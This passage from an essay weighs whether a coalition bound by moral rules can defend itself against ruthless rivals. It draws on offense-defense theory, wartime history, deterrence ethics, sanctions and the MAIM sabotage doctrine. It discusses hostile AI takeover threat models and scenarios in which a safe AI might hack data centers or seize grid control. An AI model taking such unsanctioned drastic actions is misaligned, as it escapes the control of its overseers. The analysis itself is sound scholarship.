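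Safety would therefore depend on how many laboratories could try. If 20 could, and each had a 2 percent chance of trying in any given year, the chance that at least one would try that year would be 33 percent. With five laboratories, it would be about 10 percent. In a passage quoted by BBC Science Focus, the UN's advisers warn that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, which would widen "the range of actors who might attempt" it.

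For now, restraint is easier to enforce for mirror life than it was for biological weapons, because a laboratory would need a lot of money for many years and funders can block most attempts by refusing to pay. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could lead to stronger government action. It also raises the possibility of regulating the key technologies needed to create mirror life. Such rules would matter most once the work became cheap enough for a government or private group to fund secretly, as the Soviet Union did with its much larger biological weapons program.

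## When can defense make up for refusing to attack?

A coalition that refuses to attack can still try to block its rivals' attacks. It can use walls, vaccines and secure software without breaking its own rules. If these defenses cost much less than the attacks they stop, the coalition can keep its share without copying its rivals' methods.

### What the balance measures

Scholars of war call this comparison the offense-defense balance. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defenses, the ratio is 3 to 1 and favors the defender. Other researchers have since applied the idea to hacking, missiles and disease.

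A 2026 essay from The Course Correct argues that there is no single balance between offense and defense. In its example, a country must spend three times as much as its mountainous neighbor to seize half of the neighbor's land. To seize all of it, the country might only need to match the neighbor's spending, because the neighbor has too few people to defend everywhere. Against a third country with a long, exposed coast, the same attacker might need to spend only half as much as the defender.

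Each pair of rivals also has two balances, one for each direction of attack. Suppose the mountainous neighbor could attack with a sixth of what the first country would need to defend itself. The essay multiplies the two ratios, 3 and 1/6, and gets 1/2, so both countries have more reason to attack than to defend. If the first country then builds border walls that raise the second ratio to 1, the product becomes 3 and both have more reason to defend.

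But the walls might help the coastal country. In the essay, it has a secret stock of a contagious weapon, which it has never used because the disease would spread back across the border. With the walls in place, it no longer has that fear. Good relations with the coastal country might have protected the builder better. The essay's main criticism is that people who want to speed up defensive technology neglect alliances and institutions.

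The attacker's aim matters too. An army that wants a city's factories has to leave them standing, but a group that only wants to threaten the city can use cheaper and cruder weapons.

Improving defense only partway may also leave both sides worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage. A moderate offensive advantage is worst for them because they need big arsenals to deter each other and any wars are large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less damaging.

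### When one gap is enough

Suppose a coalition must protect 100 targets, and each repels an attack 99 percent of the time. If the attacks are independent, all 100 hold only about 37 percent of the time. To have a 99 percent chance of holding them all, the coalition would need each target to repel 99.99 percent of attacks, which means cutting each target's failure rate a hundredfold.

This matters only if losing one target is a disaster. The attacker takes one target in 100 on average, so a coalition defending warehouses nearly keeps parity. But if one of the targets is a laboratory holding a contagious virus, losing it would be a disaster even if the coalition successfully defended the other 99.

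Defenders can gain the advantage if an attacker has to get past several barriers in a row. If five independent barriers each let through one attack in five, only about one attack in 3,000 will get past all of them. The Existential Risks Observatory, a nonprofit, recommends layered defenses of this kind against hostile AI. It adds that they fail if the AI can win outright in a single domain, for instance by making a deadly enough pathogen, because it then doesn't have to get past the barriers in other domains. Real barriers may also share a weakness, such as a faulty part that one supplier installed in all five.

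### What happens as both sides spend more

The balance between attack and defense can change even if both sides only do more of what they already do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that growing investment on both sides often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

In one model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several points along a border, and the defender doesn't know which. Suppose there are ten points, with room for ten attacking divisions at each, and every defending division destroys two attacking ones before it falls. With ten divisions on each side, the defender puts one at every point. The attacker sends all ten to a single point, loses two and gets eight through. With 30 on each side, the attacker can fill three points and gets 12 through. With 50, the defender has five divisions at every point, enough to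 destroy all ten attacking divisions that fit there, so none get through.

Their second model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds a random selection. If both find 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 that the defender missed. If both find 50, the attacker can expect 25, but if both find 90, the attacker can expect only 9 again. A defender who has found half the flaws is still easy to beat, since an attacker who finds only two can expect the defender to have missed one of them. If the defender has found 99, the attacker has to find all 100 to expect one that the defender missed.

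Both results depend on the defender eventually covering everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense ever could, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before there were enough to leave no gaps. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor hits 70 percent of the time. About one missile gets through if the enemy fires ten, and about nine if it fires 100. More spending on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker. Defensive drones might be able to fill the air around a target, because they can hover and coordinate, but nobody knows yet.

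At first, a constrained coalition's defenses would fail more often as it spent more on them. The coalition could easily conclude that more spending wouldn't help, and it might give up or start attacking shortly before further spending would have worked.

### Does technology change the balance much?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks large changes in the balance between attack and defense are rare. The share of the world's people who die in war each year has varied enormously since 1400 but shows almost no long-run trend, despite machine guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers have not overrun the internet. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because attackers also have to defend, as when a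 conqueror must hold the territory he takes or a hacker needs secure computers.

*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to Tabarrok, objects that deaths are a poor measure of the balance between offense and defense, because strong defenses can make a war longer and deadlier, as they did in the First World War. Changes in territory might be a better measure. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30 percent of the world's land, which suggests that attackers have often won.

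A temporary advantage can also be enough for an attacker to do permanent harm. If an army wipes out a people, it doesn't help the victims that the conquerors later have to defend themselves. An AI that doesn't need breathable air could poison the air without having to defend itself against the poison.

Tabarrok's figures are still useful evidence against the assumption that every cheap new tool must lead to disaster. But people keep few valuables where they can't protect them, so the rate of loss can also be low because they never built anything worth attacking. A coalition that could lose its position in one bad decade also can't rely much on averages over six centuries.

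### Poison gas and masks, 1915 to 1918

On April 22, 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released more than 150 tons of chlorine from cylinders. The Allies had no masks, and many of the French colonial and reserve troops opposite fled, leaving a gap about four miles wide. The Allies survived the first day because German commanders had made the mistake of treating the attack as an experiment and had few reserves to send through, which let Canadian and other Allied troops close the gap.

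Improvised cotton pads reached the front within days, followed by chemically treated hoods. During 1916 Britain began issuing the small box respirator, which drew air through a canister of charcoal and other chemicals. British medical statistics show how much less deadly gas became:

| Period | Main form of attack | Recorded gas casualties | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1915 to August 1916 | Gas clouds | 5,220 | 1,013 | 19% |
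| July 1916 to July 1917 | Various gases | 9,338 | 532 | 6% |
| July 1917 to November 1918 | Mostly mustard gas | 164,612 | 4,086 | 2.5% |

If 19 percent of the last group had died, Britain would have lost about 32,000 men instead of 4,086. Masks can't explain all of that difference, because mustard gas disables far more people than it kills. It also burns skin that a mask doesn't cover, which helps explain why casualties rose so steeply after Germany introduced it. Russia's experience is further evidence that masks mattered. Russian soldiers got good masks late and in small numbers, and by a commonly cited but shaky estimate, about 13 percent of Russia's gas casualties died, compared with 4 percent for the British Empire.

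The Allies also copied Germany's use of poison gas. Britain released chlorine at Loos in September 1915, and in places the wind blew it back over British troops. By the end of the war, Germany had produced roughly 68,000 tons of gas, and Britain and France about 63,000 tons between them.

The Allies' use of gas did not make Germany stop using it, and it did nothing to protect Allied soldiers from German gas. Its main effect was probably to handicap German troops by making them wear masks much more of the time, since a soldier in a mask sees badly and tires quickly. Masks alone could keep an army in the field, but they couldn't impose the same handicap on the enemy.

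Mustard gas comes closest to showing how well defense could work without copying the weapon. Germany first used it in July 1917, and the Allies had little of their own until the French began firing it in June 1918. In those 11 months the Allied armies suffered badly but held, even against the major German offensive of March 1918. However, they were still using other gases, so their survival can't be credited to defense alone.

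### Convoys in 1917

In February 1917 Germany began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning. Its naval staff calculated that sinking 600,000 tons a month would force Britain to make peace within about five months. Submarines sank around 860,000 tons in April, and about one in four of the ocean-going ships that left Britain that month never returned.

The Royal Navy had resisted grouping merchant ships into convoys, partly because it thought there were too many to escort. Official figures showed about 2,500 arrivals a week, but these included small coastal vessels, and only about 140 were ocean-going ships. The first trial convoy left Gibraltar in May, and regular ocean convoys followed that summer.

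Convoys worked largely by making ships harder to find. Suppose a submarine can spot a ship from 10 miles away. If 20 ships sail separately, it can meet one in any of 20 strips of ocean, each 20 miles wide. If the same ships sail in a group two miles across, there is only one strip, about 22 miles wide, so the submarine is roughly 18 times less likely to meet them. If it sinks two ships when it finds the convoy, and would have sunk every lone ship it found, losses fall about ninefold. Escorts reduce losses further by forcing the submarine to dive.

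By the end of October about 1,500 ships had reached Britain in ocean convoys, and submarines had sunk only ten ships in convoy, a loss rate of 0.7 percent. Total sinkings fell to roughly 290,000 tons in November but rose again in December as submarines hunted ships that still sailed alone.

This recovery owed almost nothing to copying Germany's attacks on merchant ships. Britain couldn't have done the same, since Germany had hardly any merchant ships left at sea. Britain was not a model of restraint, because its existing blockade of Germany caused hunger that killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. But the blockade did not protect merchant ships from torpedoes.

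Other measures besides convoys helped Britain withstand the German submarine campaign. The campaign was one of the main reasons the United States entered the war in April 1917, and American destroyers soon joined the escorts. Rationing and new farmland reduced what Britain had to import, and shipyards replaced some of the losses. A constrained coalition could use all of this help, and the American destroyers came partly because Germany had been ruthless.

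### Cyber defense in 2026

AI companies are trying to give defenders a head start. In November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for it.

Defenders can use such models to find flaws one at a time, or to prove that a whole class of flaws is absent. People write such proofs very slowly. Engineers spent 20 person-years verifying the core of one operating system, seL4. In terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a proof takes the defender straight to the point where an attacker has no flaws of that class left to find.

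It does this only for what it covers. Most of the world's software has no such proof, and no proof would stop an employee from giving a password to a fake recruiter.

A programmer can fix an ordinary software bug with an update, but a mathematical weakness in a cryptographic method may require replacing the method on every device that uses it. A defender who finds such a weakness therefore has a reason to keep it secret until people have switched.

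The best downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones, so a head start will probably be short. Whether its benefits last depends on how defenders use it. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and defenders fix 900 before rivals get equally good tools. If the rivals then find 900 of the original 1,000 at random, they can expect 90 to still work. If the defenders had fixed only 300, the rivals could expect 630. Keeping a weakness in a code secret, by contrast, protects the code's users only until someone else discovers it, unless the users replace the code first.

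The defenders' head start could last longer if attackers use similar tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that attackers gain less if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which seems likely when both use similar models. In the extreme case, rivals who catch up would find only the 900 flaws that defenders had already fixed. Developers can also check new code before releasing it, which gives them a small head start on every version if they take the time to use it.

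### Defense against disease

Biology is less favorable to defense, because a vaccine must be tested and distributed after it is designed. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators authorized the first widely tested vaccines only in December, after well over a million people had died. Even a 100-day response would give an outbreak that doubles every week time to grow about 20,000-fold.

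Masks and filtered air work without anyone knowing which germ to expect, much as the box respirator could stop more than one gas. They would therefore help against a secret weapon like those the Soviet Union developed, for which nobody could prepare the right vaccine. The Course Correct suggests that ready supplies of vaccines and treatments could make it much harder to cause a pandemic. It also notes that OpenAI has a program, Rosalind Biodefense, to speed up this kind of work. Like convoys, these measures need organization more than invention, and they fail if governments wait until an attack to buy them.

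### Scruples, law and distrust

Defenders may be slower than attackers to use equally good technology. In a 2022 discussion, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a trustworthy AI could not protect the world from an equally capable AI bent on killing everyone, short of drastic steps such as preventing the second AI from existing.

Byrnes imagined that Google DeepMind builds a safe AI and that Meta builds a dangerous one a year later. To find the dangerous AI in time, the safe one might have to break into every data center in the world, including secret military ones. That would be illegal, and Byrnes found it hard to imagine DeepMind's managers approving it. The safe AI would also need control over military computers and power grids to fix their weaknesses. Officials would hesitate to give it that control just because its makers said it was safe, whereas the dangerous AI wouldn't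 need anyone's permission to act.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that a safe AI with a head start could build overwhelming technology and industry in space without touching any country's territory. Byrnes answered that a company careful enough to have built a safe AI would probably consider that plan far too dangerous. He wasn't certain that drastic steps were necessary, but he was more confident that people needed to work out whether they were.

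The Existential Risks Observatory makes a similar argument about law. A hostile AI can copy itself onto hacked servers and hire people with stolen money, while the owners of a defensive AI are liable for what it does. The Observatory also lists advantages of staying legal, including public credibility, staff, money and help from the authorities. Nobody has measured whether these outweigh the loss of speed.

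Delay clearly leaves defenders more exposed, however. If they learn of 100 serious flaws a year and take 30 days to fix each one, about eight are unfixed at any time. If waiting for approval extends this to 90 days, about 25 are unfixed. Governments could reduce the delay without giving up their scruples by deciding in advance who may do what in an emergency. Byrnes's argument is strongest where such decisions would require countries that distrust each other to trust the same AI.

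### What people would have to give up

Some defenses would work but cost more than people are willing to pay. Soldiers could take off their masks once the gas had cleared, but if an AI made the air permanently unbreathable, everyone would have to live sealed off from it. If that cost even $10,000 per person per year, protecting eight billion people would cost $80 trillion a year, roughly two thirds of the world economy's annual output. The AI would have no similar expense. Carlsmith lists the need to protect "frail biological humans" among the ways that good values could be at a disadvantage.

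A coalition that moved its people into sealed buildings to guard against an attack would lose much of what it was defending. People may refuse to live that way because of a threat that might never arrive, and a government that forced them to would itself do serious harm.

Defending against other harms would require guards everywhere. Physicists think that empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a sufficiently extreme event might start vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space spreads at almost the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. A commenter on the published version of Carlsmith's talk pointed out that someone with very few resources might then be able to destroy everything unless there were policing everywhere, and guessed that there was about a 40 percent chance that something like this is possible.

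If a civilization had a million settlements, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of producing someone who triggered vacuum decay, the chance of at least one trigger would be 63 percent per century. No shield would stop the resulting bubble, and it would expand at almost the speed of light, so there would be almost no warning. Triggering the decay would gain nobody any territory, so it would be useful to a rival mainly as a threat.

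### Does space favor defenders?

In June 2026 the podcast host Rob Wiblin explained an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who imagined a war between two neighboring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. In each galaxy, a single civilization controls every star and has every technology that known physics allows.

The attacker could combine the power of its stars into a laser strong enough to vaporize the Earth within microseconds, and the victims would have no warning. But the attacker would be aiming with light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but it could not reliably hit billions of small habitats that kept changing course.

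Projectiles could steer towards such habitats. If they traveled at 90 percent of the speed of light, a defender who saw the launch would have at least 250,000 years to prepare. The defender would only have to nudge each projectile slightly off course. Invasion ships would have to slow down on arrival, and their engines would be visible for thousands of years. Millidge concludes that an attacker would probably use more resources than it could gain.

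A coalition that still lives in one place would have almost none of the defenses in Millidge's analysis if a rival attacked. Wiblin points out that people on Earth live on a single planet whose orbit is predictable for billions of years. Objects in Earth orbit are also close together, and warning times there are short.

The commenter who raised vacuum decay thought there was perhaps an 80 percent chance that defenders have the advantage in space. This estimate was based on a argument about distance, not a detailed calculation. Other places in space are hard to reach quickly, so whoever gets to one first can defend it with a small fraction of the resources there. The commenter added that this could be wrong, because the most efficient structures might be too big to dodge attacks, or an attacker might be able to set off destructive chain reactions. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently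 people tell him that defense wins in space.

Using the 80 percent figure, the commenter estimated that letting locust-like rivals compete freely would lose about a fifth of the future's value. But that assumes groups with good values get their territory in the first place. If defense is easy, whoever takes a galaxy first probably keeps it, as Wiblin says. A rival that got there first through fraud or recklessness could hold its gains as easily as an honest coalition could, and a coalition that refuses to attack could not take them back.

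## Can a majority stop these strategies without using them?

The coalition in Christiano's example holds 99 percent of all resources, so it can try to stop a ruthless minority instead of copying it. Christiano relies on this near the end of *The strategy-stealing assumption*, where he expects scruples to be a real handicap unless the majority can suppress people who have none.

To suppress these strategies, the majority has to notice them, work out who is responsible, respond before the gain is secure, and keep its own members contributing to the effort. If it has an independent 80 percent chance of managing each step, it manages all four only about 41 percent of the time. Western governments took almost two decades to learn the full size of the expanded Soviet biological weapons program. After the Binance theft of October 2026, the FBI named the North Korean group responsible within days,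 but by then the thieves had begun hiding the money.

A coalition can also divide over who bears the burden of enforcement. Suppose a rival is about to take 9 points of influence from the 99 groups, and stopping it would use up 2. If the groups share the burden equally, each gives up about 0.02 points to save 0.09. But a group that acted alone would give up 2 points to save 0.09 of its own, and any group can keep its 0.02 by leaving the work to the other 98. A member that stood to lose more than 2 of the 9 points would benefit from stopping the rival even if it acted alone. Enforcement is therefore easier with one dominant member, but everyone else then depends on that member's motives.

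### Is threatening retaliation already a form of copying?

Deterrence appeals to a morally constrained coalition because a threat that works hurts nobody. But a coalition that threatens to destroy an attacker's cities is planning a massacre, the kind of act its rules are meant to forbid.

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a country that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, since its enemy would probably find out about a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody, so it would be wrong. Kavka argues that the country should still form the intention. Most intentions matter only because they lead to actions, but this one changes what the enemy does, and if it succeeds the country never has to act on it. He assumes that when a disaster involving grave injustice is at stake, people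 should do whatever has the best expected result, as long as the risk that they will do something inherently evil is small.

That assumption can favor deterrence by a wide margin. Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation another 100 million. If the intention to retaliate lowers the chance of an attack from 2 percent a year to 0.1 percent, expected deaths fall from 2 million a year to 200,000. But keeping the weapons ready also creates the risk that a false alarm leads both sides to fire, killing 200 million people. If the chance of such an accident were above 0.9 percent a year, the policy would do more harm than good.

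Kavka's argument also implies that good and rational people can't simply decide to have this intention, because they know they would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. They would first have to become people who care more about revenge than about innocent lives, or else give control to someone vengeful or to an automatic device. Kavka concludes that good people could sometimes be right to corrupt themselves, and that people who are already partly corrupt could be wrong to reform. A coalition that acted on this conclusion would become more like its rival, even if it never harmed anyone.

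McMahan argues in *Deterrence and Deontology* that probably the most widely accepted moral objection to nuclear deterrence is that intending a massacre is wrong even if the massacre never happens. He rejects this objection, though he thinks there are other strong moral arguments against the policy.

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agrees with Kavka that it could be right to form an intention that would be wrong to fulfill, but he thinks real nuclear deterrence never requires this. After an attack, a president would not know how much of the country was left, or whether a counterattack might stop the war or destroy missiles the enemy had not yet fired. So the president can intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right at the time. Lewis thinks this is frightening enough to deter an enemy, since even a strike on unfired missiles would do terrible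 damage around them, and no enemy could be sure that an angry president would stop there. Lewis would remove from their posts any officers who meant to retaliate whether or not it was right.

This policy should suit a strong majority, because the force it could justify using would already frighten most rivals. But the policy relies on the enemy having something to lose. Lewis describes the Soviet leaders of his time as cautious and easy to deter. A group that has bound itself to destroy the world if its demands are refused is not so easy to deter, and neither is an AI that could survive the counterattack.

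### Reprisals and supreme emergencies

In the law of war, a reprisal is an otherwise illegal act that a government commits to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Moir's *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* lists the conditions a reprisal must meet. The enemy must have broken the law first, and other remedies must have failed. The government itself must make the decision, give reasonable notice, and declare the act a reprisal. The reprisal must be proportionate to the original offense, aim at compliance rather than revenge, and end once the enemy complies.

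Even with these conditions, reprisals usually hurt people who had nothing to do with the original crime, and they tend to provoke further crimes. Iraq defended some of its attacks on Iranian civilians in the 1980s as reprisals. In 1984, after an air attack on an Iranian town killed many civilians, the UN Secretary-General described a cycle of reprisals and counter-reprisals.

Governments have gradually outlawed most reprisals. They banned reprisals against prisoners of war in 1929, and against the wounded and civilians under occupation in 1949. A 1977 protocol, which now has 174 parties, extended the ban to all enemy civilians. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, reprisals also may never target the natural environment, objects that civilians need to survive, or installations containing dangerous forces, such as dams. Moir adds that no reprisal may use chemical weapons,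 because governments have since banned them under all circumstances. Nixon kept a chemical arsenal in 1969 for retaliation that would therefore be illegal today.

The main objection to these bans is that they remove a means of enforcement without replacing it. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that war crimes trials could now serve that purpose, but Moir concedes that recent wars offer little compelling evidence for this. Britain and the United States still insist that customary law allows reprisals against civilians. Moir doubts that either would carry them out, and thinks both see value in keeping the threat. If so, they are relying on the kind of bluff that Kavka's country couldn't use.

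The philosopher Michael Walzer defends a different exception in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argues that a country may attack civilians in a "supreme emergency", when it faces an imminent defeat that would bring a horror such as mass slaughter and has no other way to prevent it. He thinks Britain could justify bombing German cities from 1940 until 1942, but not once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and Germany had begun to suffer defeats. Benbaji points out in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* that Germany's own attacks on civilians play no part in this argument. Walzer bases the exception on how terrible a German victory would have been.

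Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, disputes Walzer's account of the emergency. Britain had a great deal of help from Australia, Canada and India in 1940, and it had ways to fight other than bombing cities. Walzer admits that he simplified the history. Bellamy argues that a government in such danger always has better options, because it can attack military targets and accept a greater risk to nearby civilians without aiming at them.

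Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends the supreme emergency exception as narrow and consistent with the rest of Walzer's thought. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, finds the exception too vague but is also dissatisfied with the critics' alternatives.

In *Emergency ethics*, an essay in *Arguing About War*, Walzer tries to prevent abuse of the exception by demanding something like the certainty a jury needs in a capital case, and he warns against leaders who are "too easily overwhelmed". A coalition with 99 percent of all resources could hardly ever pass this test, because it would nearly always have another way to defend itself. A coalition close to defeat would have a better claim to the exception, but also a stronger motive to exaggerate the danger.

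The moral difficulty mostly disappears if the coalition punishes only the offender. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, starts from the principle behind self-defense, that when wrongdoers knowingly force others to choose between harming them and being harmed, it is fairer for the wrongdoers to suffer the harm. He argues that this principle can also justify some violence meant to deter them. His argument gives no reason to kill a dictator's subjects, whom Lewis describes as victims of the same enemy. A coalition can try commanders, seize their money or destroy the weapons they used without copying them in any important sense. But it has to identify and reach them, and the people most likely to order an atrocity are often well protected.

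### Shutting a rival out

A coalition can also refuse to trade with an offender. This favors the majority if both sides gain equally from trade, because the majority loses a smaller share of what it has. Suppose trade is worth 0.3 points to each side. Ending it would reduce a rival's 1 point by 30 percent and a coalition's 99 points by about 0.3 percent.

Economic sanctions between countries have a mixed record. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg examined 204 cases for the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* and judged 34 percent at least partly successful. Sanctions meant to win a modest change in policy worked about half the time, but those meant to disrupt a military adventure worked only 21 percent of the time. In 1997, Robert Pape reviewed 40 successes from an earlier edition, which covered 115 cases, and accepted only five. He argued that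 force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others.

Much of this disagreement is about what sanctions achieved on their own. A majority that also has an army may not care whether the army or the sanctions persuaded its rival, but a coalition that hopes to avoid force should take Pape's count seriously. Sanctions may also work better than either count suggests, because many targets give in to the threat before sanctions are imposed. The political scientist Daniel Drezner has argued that studies of imposed sanctions therefore overrepresent stubborn targets.

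Drezner also argues that results vary partly because a government resists harder when it expects more disputes with the country imposing sanctions, since a concession now would weaken it next time. Allies have less to fear from conceding, so sanctions tend to work worst against committed enemies, the rivals that a coalition most needs to stop. He found that sanctions by several countries worked better when an international organization supported them because, he argues, members were less likely to drop out.

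A coalition that only wants to keep a rival weak doesn't need the rival to concede. Sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s did not remove Saddam Hussein, but they limited what he could import, and after the 2003 invasion inspectors found no stockpiles of newly made chemical or biological weapons. The sanctions also impoverished ordinary Iraqis, who had no say in his policies. Exclusion can therefore hurt unprotected people, and a coalition that cares about them has to weigh that harm. Exclusion would achieve very little against an AI that could supply all its own needs.

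### Sabotaging a bid for dominance

Punishment and exclusion come too late if one successful act would make a rival too powerful to stop. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a government using AI to automate AI research might quickly gain overwhelming military power or lose control of the AI. Either outcome would threaten every other country. They expect rival governments to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and they think fear of sabotage will discourage anyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

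A government could escalate its sabotage in steps, beginning by spying on the project. Next it might secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, and then launch open cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, and threats against targets unrelated to AI would be a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think a project would be hard to protect. Putting a data center deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers might still get in.

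To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that governments agree on what each step means, build large data centers far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. Inspectors would help governments tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. An AI could inspect a site and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing the site's secrets. The paper also suggests off-switches that several countries would control together.

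A morally constrained coalition could accept much of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), since corrupting a training run kills nobody. Sabotaging a project would also be fairer than bombing the country that hosts it. But any rival that considered the coalition's own AI too dangerous could sabotage it too, however careful its developers were. MAIM would preserve parity by holding everyone back, at least among countries with hackers good enough to sabotage each other's projects.

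Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation have criticized the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction discourages a first strike because the victim would strike back, whereas MAIM would have governments strike before the other side has attacked anyone.

The majority would have to act on uncertain evidence. Suppose 5 of 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and spies flag 90 percent of those but also 10 percent of the rest. They would flag 14 projects on average, and about two thirds of those would be harmless. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1 percent, only about a sixth of the flagged projects would be harmless. Inspections therefore matter more to the plan than the cyberweapons do, but a government that wanted dominance would have the most reason to refuse inspections.

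Timing is another difficulty. If AI made research ten times faster, a project that stayed hidden for three months would make two and a half years of progress at the old rate. There may be no obvious moment at which ordinary improvement becomes a bid for dominance, so a government might attack too early or wait too long. Sabotage may also delay the project by only a few weeks. If the target has nuclear weapons, a missile strike on its data center could start the war that the plan is supposed to prevent.

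Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because each side would suspect the other of cheating. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has the same verification problem, but it lets governments act on their suspicions. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and see it as a way to gain time for better inspections and agreements.

### Forbidding dangerous competitors

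Agreements don't work on a rival with locust-like values, so Carlsmith considers forbidding anyone to create such agents, or stopping them before they become strong. The rules might also limit space settlement, population growth, new technology or military spending.

Carlsmith finds this frightening. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. But he points out that people may want similar controls for other reasons, such as preventing anyone from creating sadistic minds or spreading instructions for a weapon that could destroy everything.

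He worries first that people who call for more control imagine their favorite version and get a worse one. The authority that forbids locust-like agents might become a tyranny, or it might just be incompetent, or behave like a guild that keeps out newcomers to protect its members. Even a well-run authority could prevent the experiments through which people discover better ways to live, and it might forbid something valuable by mistake.

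Enforcement would be hard to keep up for as long as the danger lasted. Pressure towards valuing power for its own sake can arise within companies, governments and the enforcing authority itself, and an authority that tried to eliminate it everywhere might have to stop all change. If the prohibition had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any century, it would have a 37 percent chance of surviving 100,000 years. A 90 percent chance of lasting a million years would require a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per century.

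Waiting to see whether a prohibition is necessary could also be a mistake. Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk pointed out that a space probe may be impossible to recall after launch. If defense is easy in space, outsiders could not rescue the victims of a cruel government around a distant star. That is a reason to agree on some rules before settlement begins, while one authority can still reach everyone.

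Some people would leave competition much freer. One commenter thought the right amount of competition in the long run is probably far more than people find comfortable. A member of Carlsmith's audience argued that markets reward companies for giving people what they want, so competition between AI systems might favor good ones. Carlsmith answered that markets serve whoever can pay, and the agents with money in the future may want very little that humans would recognize as good. But he allows that constant competition might produce as much variety as an ecosystem.

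One commenter estimated that free competition with locust-like rivals would reduce the future's value by about a fifth, which allows a rough comparison with the danger of tyranny. Suppose a prohibition would prevent that whole loss but might turn into a permanent tyranny in which the future was worth nothing. It would be worth having only if the chance of tyranny were below about 20 percent. The commenter still wanted serious precautions while people remain unsure whether defense has the advantage in space.

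Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require substantial constraint on competition, at least when it involves locust-like values. He prefers to constrain it much as liberal democracies constrain markets, by setting specific limits and leaving the rest alone. He admits that this is a fairly ordinary answer. It also wouldn't help against a civilization outside the authority's reach that had never limited competition, though he guesses that life is too rare for this to matter.

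### Keeping the enforcers different

A coalition that suppresses its rivals will need spies, weapons and the power to decide who counts as a danger, all of which a tyranny also uses. Enforcers may use these tools most freely against the weak, as Britain did when it burned slave ships in Brazil's harbors but backed down before the United States. Enforcers may also start to treat ordinary competition as a threat, because any dominant company or country can describe its challengers as reckless.

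The rules on reprisals suggest some safeguards. An authority that must give notice, try milder remedies first and stop when the offender complies will find it harder to turn enforcement into conquest. It can also punish only what agents do, which outsiders can check more easily than what those agents value. That would leave less room for abuse, but the authority could not stop an agent with locust-like values before it had done anything.

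Walzer thinks leaders should carry some guilt even when they are justified in breaking the rules. He approves of the British government's refusal after the war to honor Arthur Harris, who had led the bombing of German cities. Refusing such honors makes it harder to treat an emergency measure as normal policy, although this refusal came too late to protect anyone in those cities.

Shared control, like the joint off-switches that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, could prevent some abuses. Suppose five members control the coalition's weapons, and each has a 10 percent chance of supporting an unjustified attack. If any one of them can order it, the chance of an attack is 41 percent. If three have to agree, it falls below 1 percent. The coalition could still act when an attack is justified. If each member has a 10 percent chance of wrongly opposing a justified attack, at least three will support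 it 99 percent of the time.

These figures assume that the members make their mistakes independently. If all five would profit from crushing the same competitor, they may all find the same weak evidence convincing. The competitor would then be safer with a judge who had nothing to gain, but a coalition that includes nearly everyone may have trouble finding one.
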